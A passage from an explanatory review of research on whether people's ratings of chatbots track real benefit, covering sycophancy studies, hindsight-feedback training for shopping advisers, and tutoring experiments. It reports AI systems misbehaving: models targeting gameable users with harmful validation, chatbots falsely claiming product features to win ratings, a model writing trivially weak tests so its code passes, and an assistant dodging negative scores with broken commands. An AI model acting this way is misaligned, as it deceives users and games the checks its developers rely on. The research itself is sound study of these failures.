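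That is some evidence against the idea that training on real ratings quickly leads to finely targeted behavior, but the evidence is limited because each person gave only about 46 ratings on average, and the study did not look for users who reward harmful advice. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a model trained on everyone's ratings can still learn which kinds of prompts go with which preferences. The therapy chatbot targeted people this way, using notes in the prompt and no personal profile.

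### Do larger models behave better?

Llama-3-8B is much smaller than current assistants, but Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The most thorough follow-up had less uniform results. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the users gameable. They measured targeting as the difference in harmful behavior between gameable and non-gameable users.

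Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy-talk, where the rank correlation between model size and targeting was −0.84. They targeted them more in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to the settings. In therapy-talk, the model plays a therapist and reads an explicit description of a vulnerable user, which larger models seem better at taking as a reason for caution. In their version of action-advice, the only cue is that some users write as if they want validation, and larger models seem better at noticing and exploiting it.

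Safety training made a large difference in therapy-talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size did so little or not at all. The training method probably matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five answers per prompt, so training could reinforce a harmful answer only if it was one of those five. KTO picked the extremes of 160 conversations, so one rare harmful answer could be enough. The models could also raise their ratings in harmless ways, such as asking the user a question.

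The therapy-talk result therefore partly contradicts the original study, and the results in the other two settings suggest the problem could grow with model size. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading assistant.

### What if approval is only one of several signals?

Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot on approval until approval stopped rising, then kept the version that earned the most. Their main runs had no separate reward for accuracy or safety, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined approval with other signals.

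Even strong training on one signal doesn't always increase harm. In another of their experiments, El and Zou trained two models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that would appeal to simulated readers. Both models' posts became more popular. With text feedback, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

A second signal can outweigh approval, as in the business plan example. For the gameable users in the table above, a safety reward with equal weight would have to lower the validating answer's score by more than 0.7, however rare such users are. This only works if the safety model classifies the answer as harmful. It would probably catch advice to take methamphetamine, but it could easily miss a remark about tiring subtitles.

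## Whether people prefer the answers that help them

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which of their simulated users would reward harmful advice. To learn what real people reward, researchers have to measure how much someone likes an answer separately from how it affects them. Several studies published in 2026 did this for advice about personal conflicts. Others did it for schoolwork, where a test can measure what a student learned whether or not she enjoyed the lesson.

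### How often chatbots take the user's side

Most earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a chatbot would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a kind that such tests miss, in which the chatbot approves of what the user did. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user by disagreeing.

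They gave 11 language models three sets of prompts and had another model judge whether each answer endorsed the user's actions:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than people did. The human rate was 39%.
- Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose authors had lost the vote. The models sided with the author 51% of the time.
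- The last 6,560 described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed these 47% of the time.

The study's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates for advice and for harmful acts also leave out answers that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

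### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts that readers had voted against. They read a reply that endorsed or criticized what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

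The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored, on a seven-point scale, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
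| Willing to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Repair" meant apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behavior. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, a drop of about 10% (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75 points). Messages to the other person showed a similar pattern, with 75% including an apology or admission of fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

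If a company ran this as a live test and recorded only the last two rows, it would release the sycophantic version, much as OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it influenced their judgment of the conflict just as much. A warm tone made no difference to that judgment. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be why they influenced people's judgment. Participants still often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

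### Is it good for people to apologize?

The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read the neutral replies the researchers tried out as mild agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of each gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. They also can't show whether the gap in approval arose because people like flattery or mostly because they dislike criticism.

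It is also unclear whether becoming more willing to apologize was good for the participants. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd of readers had already judged the author to be at fault, so an apology seems right. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and the critical chatbot disapproved of the participant's behavior in all of them, though some participants were presumably in the right. For someone with a bullying partner, being more willing to apologize could be harmful. And when an apology is due, much of the benefit goes to the person who receives it, who doesn't rate the chatbot's answers.

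Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes that the study covered only brief interactions, and willingness to apologize is only an intention. Asking both sides a month later how the relationship was going would have come closer to measuring benefit. The safest conclusion is that people rated advice more highly when it made them surer of themselves, even when most outsiders thought they were wrong.

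### Choosing between three chatbots

Each of these participants dealt with only one adviser, so none of them chose flattery over criticism. In the 2026 paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance.

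People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely than anyone else to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

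Many participants therefore seem to have chosen comfort without mistaking it for good advice. They benefited if benefit means getting what one chooses, and feeling understood has some value by most other standards too. The problem arises if a developer treats the choice as a judgment of the advice's quality and trains one assistant for everyone. The other 45% would then get an adviser they had tried and not chosen.

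*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found that people also prefer agreement on opinions. Its 1,000 participants talked to assistants with assigned personalities and views, and consistently preferred and trusted the ones that shared their opinions. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which talking about politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme.

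### A million and a half conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use by analyzing 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's assistant. To protect users' privacy, they used an automated tool to rate and summarize the conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

They were looking for what they call disempowerment. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. This is close to defining benefit as what people would endorse if they were well informed. Relying on a machine isn't disempowering by itself. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but she still gets where she wants to go.

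Since a transcript rarely shows what happened next, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of harm:

- Beliefs were at risk when, for example, Claude answered a user's elaborate theory of persecution with "CONFIRMED".
- Value judgments were at risk when users let Claude decide what was right, and it pronounced someone in their lives "toxic" or "narcissistic".
- Actions were at risk when Claude wrote every message in a courtship, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and the user seemed to send them unchanged.

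Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and this vulnerability made the other risks more likely.

Sharma and colleagues measured approval using a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average.

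### Regret requires noticing

In conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, approval fell below average when users had apparently acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and come back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, approval stayed above average.

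The difference makes sense, because someone who sends a message that doesn't sound like her can realize her mistake when she rereads it or sees how the other person reacts. But if she comes to believe that her neighbors are spying on her, she can't regard that belief as a mistake while she still holds it, and she will be grateful to the assistant that helped convince her. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore warn a developer about harms that users have noticed, but users who are still deceived will rate the assistant as if it had helped them.

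The timing of a rating also matters, because a user typically rates a draft before she sends it, while it still looks clever. A later rating would reflect more of her regret. Waiting would help much less with the user with the false belief, unless something had changed her mind by then.

The data can't prove this explanation. Expressions of regret were among the signs that a user had acted against her values, so the way the researchers found these cases accounts for some of the low approval. Sharma and colleagues also caution that they have no counterfactual, so they don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer or what those users would have done without Claude. People who ask about their love lives may give thumbs-up more readily than people who ask about spreadsheets, as Meta found with hearts. In that case the high approval would reflect who was asking, and the risky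 answers would have no uplift. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues make this less likely, because participants received randomly assigned replies and still rated the sycophantic ones higher.

Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem in one comparison by giving a reward model different answers to the same invented prompts. Although its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment. The researchers suggest that ratings may capture only people's short-term preferences. They add that people may have a lasting desire to defer to someone else, which a longer wait before asking for a rating would not change.

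The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

### A chatbot that argues back

Braden Hall and William Hart tested whether people get something from being challenged that they don't get from agreement. Lee (2026) describes their experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, in a Korean blog post titled *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

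People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who got the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, which partly makes up for the missing neutral condition in the earlier experiments. Cheng and colleagues had likewise found that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. The "sycophantic" condition in these studies therefore fairly represents the chatbots people were already using.

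The results are weaker evidence of benefit. People's sense that they learned something is another opinion about the conversation, and they may write longer replies because they are defending themselves. Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that each participant had one conversation on one kind of topic. Someone in distress may also need comfort first, and a chatbot that objects to everything would be as useless as one that always agrees.

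Making a chatbot less agreeable seems technically easy. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which eight models talked to simulated users with delusional beliefs. Adding a single instruction not to reinforce those beliefs to please the user cut the share of answers affirming the beliefs by 73.8%. The commercial problem is harder, because Hall and Hart's participants were less inclined to return to the chatbot that made them think.

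But challenge doesn't have to be unpleasant. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* compares a gentle style of counseling with a confrontational one. Almost all participants found the chatbot fun to talk to, and only a few of those who got the confrontational version said they felt coerced. *Designed to Agree*, a post by Slachmuijlder, describes experiments by Hruschka and Appel with 1,035 American adults, in which chatbots that challenged people constructively reduced political polarization. The post also cites a survey whose respondents said they wanted AI to challenge them more. People may say this sincerely and still choose an agreeable chatbot when one is available.

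### Feeling that one has learned

In Hall and Hart's experiment, people thought they learned more from the chatbot they enjoyed less. In *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), by contrast, students most often named the same tool, ChatGPT, as the easiest, the most enjoyable and the one that taught them the most. They had done computer science tasks with two of three tools: Google Search, ChatGPT and another chatbot called Aida.

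*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) suggests that ease may matter more than fun when people judge how much they have learned. Participants learned from an essay, a chatbot or a game. They enjoyed the essay and the game about equally, with average ratings of 3.50 and 3.53, but rated their learning at 4.07 for the essay and 3.30 for the game, which was harder to follow. The chatbot was as easy to follow as the essay and got the highest rating for learning, 4.29.

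If people judge their learning partly by how easily it went, they will give too much credit to an assistant that supplies finished answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an extreme case. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given difficult questions, which they could always decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

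Ordinary advice is right much more often than the advice participants received, so these figures are weak evidence about whether AI helps on average. They do show that confidence can rise while accuracy falls sharply. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes helped somewhat, as participants then asked for less advice, followed it less and got more answers right. People who give an answer a thumbs-up don't have these incentives to be right.

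### Practicing mathematics with GPT-4

An exam measures learning without relying on how students feel about it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment to use one, which took place in 2023 with a model that is now several generations old. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey worked on practice problems after a mathematics lesson, then took an exam on the same material with no help.

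Some classes practiced with only their books and notes. Others used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to give hints but not the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score | How students thought they did |
|---|---|---|---|
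| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | No worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | Better |

(All comparisons are with students who had only books and notes.)

Practice scores are a response that a tutoring company can easily record and raise, and both chatbots did very well by that measure. Students with GPT Base seem to have relied on it for answers that they would otherwise have had to work out themselves, as they had to on the exam.

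The students didn't notice the loss. Those who had used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as anyone else, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than students with no chatbot. They seem to have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, which matched the exam results, but they misjudged how either chatbot compared with having none. A developer who used such opinions to choose between the two versions would have chosen correctly, but would also have believed that both were at least as good as a textbook.

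The safeguards prevented the harm but produced no detectable gain on the exam. Even with the better chatbot, which raised practice scores by 127%, those scores were a very poor guide to what students would remember.

### Tutors that students like and learn from

Later results have been more encouraging. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with class sessions in a Harvard physics course. Each of 194 students had one lesson with the tutor and another in class, and the order varied between groups. Students learned more in less time with the tutor, and felt more engaged and motivated. The class sessions were a strong comparison, because students spent them solving problems together with instructors on hand. But the tests came right after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered by the end of the course.

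Liking and learning also rose together in a trial by Fidan and Gencel, which *A qualitative systematic review on AI empowered self-regulated learning in higher education* summarizes. They gave 144 trainee teachers in Turkey instructional videos, and some of the teachers also got a chatbot that answered questions and gave immediate feedback. Those with the chatbot scored higher on quizzes and were more satisfied and motivated than those who only watched the videos.

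Extra engagement doesn't guarantee benefit. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people read up on debated topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users spent longer, but afterward they didn't come up with more new arguments or show better critical reasoning than the search engine users. A company tracking time spent would have counted the chatbot as an improvement, although its users may have spent longer just because they had more text to read.

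Like GPT Tutor, the Harvard tutor had worked solutions in its instructions and guided students toward an answer without giving it to them. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, so the difference in exam results came from how the researchers had set them up. Students were happy with the versions that made them do the work, but they could not tell from how practice felt whether the work had helped.

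## Feedback given after the outcome is known

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the conversation at once, but she learns whether the television suits her only when she gets it home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings from each of those two moments and compared the results. (The title is short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

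### The shopping adviser

Each simulated shop offers three versions of one product, such as a television or a dishwasher. Every version has a price and eight features, and the shop's list marks each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot has the whole list, but the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. She has one requirement, such as 3D movie playback, and otherwise wants to pay as little as possible.

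The researchers score how well she does, which they call true utility:

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet her requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable version divided by the price she paid

Buying the cheapest suitable television scores 1. A customer who pays 1,500 dollars when a suitable one costs 1,200 scores 0.8. The score measures benefit as an outcome, but the customer's own needs define that benefit, so nobody is overruling her taste. A negative average means customers would have been better off leaving without buying.

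### Why a rating on the spot rewards optimism

The formal argument begins when the conversation ends, at time k. The customer then acts for another N steps, and her utility is

U = the sum, from t = k to k + N, of γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)

Here s_t is the state of the world (including what the television can do), a_t is what the customer does, θ stands for her preferences, and r is how good each step is for her. γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. EU(s, z; θ) is her expected utility when the world is in state s and her state of mind is z. Her state of mind matters because it determines what she does.

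A customer who rates the chatbot on the spot has to predict her utility. A customer who rates it later can go by what happened. Liang and colleagues write the two values as

- foresight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from her own beliefs, b(s | z)
- hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a separate model's estimate of the world

The chatbot influences z, which appears twice in the foresight value. It can therefore raise that value by helping the customer choose well or by making her believe that the television is better than it is. In the hindsight value, z affects only what she does, so making her overestimate the television does not in itself raise the value.

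Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a television has a 20% chance of playing 3D movies, and that buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, or 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it assures her that the television plays 3D movies, she becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9, while the hindsight value is −0.6 on average. Training on foresight value therefore rewards the assurance, while training on hindsight value penalizes it.

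Feedback given in hindsight still leaves out whatever happens after the rating. Liang and colleagues prove that, when an evaluator compares two chatbots, this omission can distort the difference between them by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r is the utility at each step, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and N is the number of steps between the interaction and the rating. If r ranges from 0 to 1, each step is a month and γ is 0.9, total utility can reach 10, and the error can be as large as 9 for an immediate rating, 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters almost as much as the present, total utility can reach 100, and the error after a year can still be as large as 88.

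### Training on simulated outcomes

Waiting for real customers would be slow, and some of them would have to live with bad advice. Liang and colleagues simulated the wait instead:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A "world model", a language model that predicts outcomes, reports whether the purchase meets her requirement.
3. She compares two such conversations about the same three products and picks the one with the better service.
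4. The program trains the chatbot to behave more as it did in the conversation she picked.

Ordinary training on approval skips step 2. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly large open model, as both the customer and the world model. The chatbots were the much smaller Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, each trained on 10,000 comparisons. The two main training methods were Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

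These are the results for Llama 2, with satisfaction converted to a five-point scale:

| Training method | When customers judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | On the spot | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 3.8 | +0.18 |
| DPO | On the spot | 4.9 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 3.7 | +0.18 |

Customers gave nearly perfect ratings on average, although at least 71% of them bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The 71% follows from the average score of −0.71, since no purchase can score below −1.

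*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same shopping models, measured how often Llama 3 claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. Training on immediate satisfaction raised the rate of such claims from 21% to 85% when the list left the feature unspecified, and from 12% to 68% when the list showed that the feature was absent. The researchers also tested the model on the same facts with multiple-choice questions and found that its estimates had changed much less than its claims, so the training had mainly weakened the connection between what the model estimated and what it claimed.

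Hindsight training also improved truthfulness outside the shop setting. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original Llama 3 had an average score of 44%, compared with 43% for the version trained on immediate ratings and 50% for the version trained on simulated outcomes.

### One customer and two answers

In one test, a customer needed a television that could play 3D movies. Options A and B could play them and cost $1,807 and $1,475. Option C cost $953, but the list did not show whether it could play them.

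The Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that all three televisions played 3D movies and that C was the cheapest. She bought C. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes told her that A and B played 3D movies, that it was unspecified whether C did, and that B was cheaper than A. She bought B, which scores 1.

Before either television arrives, the first conversation looks better, because the customer seems to have met her requirement and saved 522 dollars. But if C turns out not to play 3D movies, she scores −1.

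### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop in ten of these scenarios, half with each version of Llama 3. Participants asked about features and prices and received replies the chatbot had written in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

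| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no real difference between the chatbots, since a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The result is also encouraging for companies that worry customers will like a chatbot less if it is honest. The simulated customers rated the honest chatbot more than a point lower, but real people liked the two about equally.

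The study took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or received a television. The researchers assigned the requirements and told buyers whether the product met them. Outside a study, the buyer has to discover the problem herself and connect it with what the chatbot said.

### When the simulation is wrong

A world model can make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues reply that these don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to misrepresent the product. They also repeated the PPO training with Llama 2 predicting the outcomes itself. Its predictions were less accurate than the large model's, but true utility still reached +0.12, compared with +0.18 with the large model.

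That reply covers mistakes the chatbot could cause by talking, but not mistakes about the products themselves. If a world model underestimates how often borrowers default on a certain loan, training will favor recommending that loan, even if the chatbot describes it honestly. The shop was an easy case because the list of features contained most of the answers, whereas advice about changing careers has no such list.

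Training a model on a good predictor's feedback can also make the predictor unreliable. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a model that proposes ways to train other models and learns from predictions of how well each proposal will work. A fixed predictor gave useful feedback early on but became less reliable as the proposing model changed. Developers would need to keep checking the predictor against real results.

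They should also be careful about how they train it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a world model whose estimates of how often a push would go wrong were off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons, using the same kind of formula as a standard reward model, moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that never occur. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. An assistant that has learned from people's preferences may therefore be a poor choice for simulating the results of its own advice.

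The simulated customers are another possible source of error. In a separate check, their choice of shop matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. But with so few scenarios, a simulated customer who agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

### What the customer never finds out

Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own hindsight training. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. Options A and B both had such racks, but A cost 950 dollars and B cost 770. The Llama 2 chatbot trained on simulated outcomes told her that only A met her requirement, so she bought A and paid 180 dollars too much.

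The simulated outcome showed only whether a purchase met the customer's requirement. Option A met it and so counted as a success, but the customer did not learn about the cheaper dishwasher. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, in which the customer learns everything about all three options. This made satisfaction match utility, but real customers rarely get this information.

People who buy nothing learn even less. In the study with participants, they received no new information before the second rating, so a chatbot that talked someone out of buying a suitable television would not have lost approval for it. The simulated film fan whom a booking chatbot discouraged from going to a festival also received no new information.

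Businesses similarly miss some effects of their decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) points out that when a shop's shelves are empty, its sales records don't show the customers who wanted to buy. A customer who receives a short delivery may also wait weeks before cutting her orders. An AI agent managing the stock therefore learns from records that its own earlier decisions affected.

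Liang and colleagues concede that a single simulated report may be too simple for outcomes that develop over years. They suggest simulations that unfold over time and adapt to the user's circumstances, but they have not tested any.

### Looking back without a comparison

A person may know how things turned out without knowing what the advice contributed. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a survey, and 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

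The survey included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being had also improved more. A developer with only these delayed answers would conclude that the advice worked.

But the control group showed the same one-point gap between people who followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies and those who didn't. Average well-being at follow-up was also nearly the same whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial had no group that skipped the chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

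A delayed rating, like a response model, doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. Simulation can provide that comparison because the simulated customer in step 3 sees how both conversations turned out. A real customer buys only one television, so with real people the comparison requires a randomized trial.

Such trials sometimes reverse the first impression. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which relationship-seeking chatbots improved users' mood during conversations more than relationship-avoiding ones. That advantage shrank with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve users' psychological or social health. By contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that an assistant designed to support students' well-being slightly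 reduced loneliness and increased their sense of belonging.

### When the advice changes the judge

The formal argument for hindsight uses a single θ, so it assumes that the customer's preferences stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for someone who needs a 3D television, but less so for someone who talks to a chatbot every night about how to live.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She would now rate the assistant highly, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

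Judging everything by the person's final standards gives an assistant what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" to change those standards. In their numerical example, Bob would score being shown conspiracy theories at −100 now and +100 once he believes them, so the best policy under his final standards is to get him to believe them.

Using the person's original standards instead would prevent the assistant from helping them change for the better. If a therapy user starts out approving of unhealthy habits of thought, the assistant would keep encouraging those habits. Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing only behavior that is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold, but often only doing nothing meets that requirement. They compare eight rules in all, and each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

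Some evidence suggests that chatbots can shift people's standards within weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes an experiment that assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. In hindsight, someone may sincerely rate the chatbot highly partly because it made her friends seem tiring.

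### Training on real behavior

The company behind the coding tool Cursor argues that simulating users inevitably introduces errors, so it trains its assistant, Composer, on what real programmers do after Composer responds. One signal is whether Composer's edits stay in the code. According to a summary by daily.dev, edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company can release a new version of Composer every five hours.

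An edit that users keep is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, although users can also keep an edit because nobody checked it. The assistant sometimes avoided negative scores by issuing broken commands. It also asked unnecessary questions, which put off edits that users could have rejected.

Cursor's method also requires software on the user's computer that turns her actions into training data. A programmer may accept that for code, and a shop already knows which televisions customers return. But an assistant that gives advice about marriages would have to find out how the marriages turned out, and many users would reasonably refuse to tell it. Simulation avoids this intrusion but introduces the errors Cursor wants to avoid.

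Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have a different reason to keep real outcomes out of training. In *MONA*, they worry that an AI system rewarded for later results can learn to tamper with how people measure them. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Their method, MONA, stopped this by rewarding each step separately, using an overseer's prediction of how useful the step would be and never the observed result.

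Liang and colleagues distrust feedback based on predicted outcomes because a chatbot can inflate the predictions, while Farquhar and colleagues distrust feedback based on observed outcomes because a system can corrupt them. Both dangers are real, but they apply in different situations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't fix sycophancy, where a single pleasing answer earns the reward, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems. Hindsight training works best when the chatbot can't affect how the outcome is recorded. For example, a shopping adviser rewarded for low return rates could learn to talk customers out of returning things.

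Schools already measure learning outcomes with exams, but developers mostly train AI tutors on measures that are available sooner. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to prefer replies after which another model predicted that the student would answer correctly. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the reward depended on whether a simulated student could solve the problem after the conversation. A tutor can get this reward by giving away the solution, so the researchers also rewarded good teaching. They acknowledge that measuring learning requires a delayed test on new problems.

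In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome, such as whether students learned or completed a task. One of the most convincing results they describe comes from Chung and colleagues, who ran a tutor in high schools for five months. The tutor chose the difficulty of practice problems based on signals collected during practice. Students who used it did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who got the problems in a fixed order.

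## When a rise in response shows a rise in benefit

An exam can show what students learned from a tutor, but most companies have no comparable measure of benefit. They record purchases, clicks or ratings, and have to judge from these whether people are better off. If the response is yes-or-no, such as buying or not buying, simple algebra shows what they would need to know to make that judgment.

### Three parts of the benefit

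As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's responses with and without the action. Let W(a, y) be how well off she is by the chosen standard of benefit, where a is 1 if she gets the action and y is 1 if she responds. The action's benefit to her is W(1, Y(1)) − W(0, Y(0)). Adding and subtracting W(1, Y(0)) turns this into

[W(1, Y(0)) − W(0, Y(0))] + [W(1, Y(1)) − W(1, Y(0))]

The left bracket is the direct effect, which is what the action does to her if her response stays as it would have been without the action. A text message that interrupts dinner has a negative direct effect, and a coupon has a positive one for someone who would have bought anyway.

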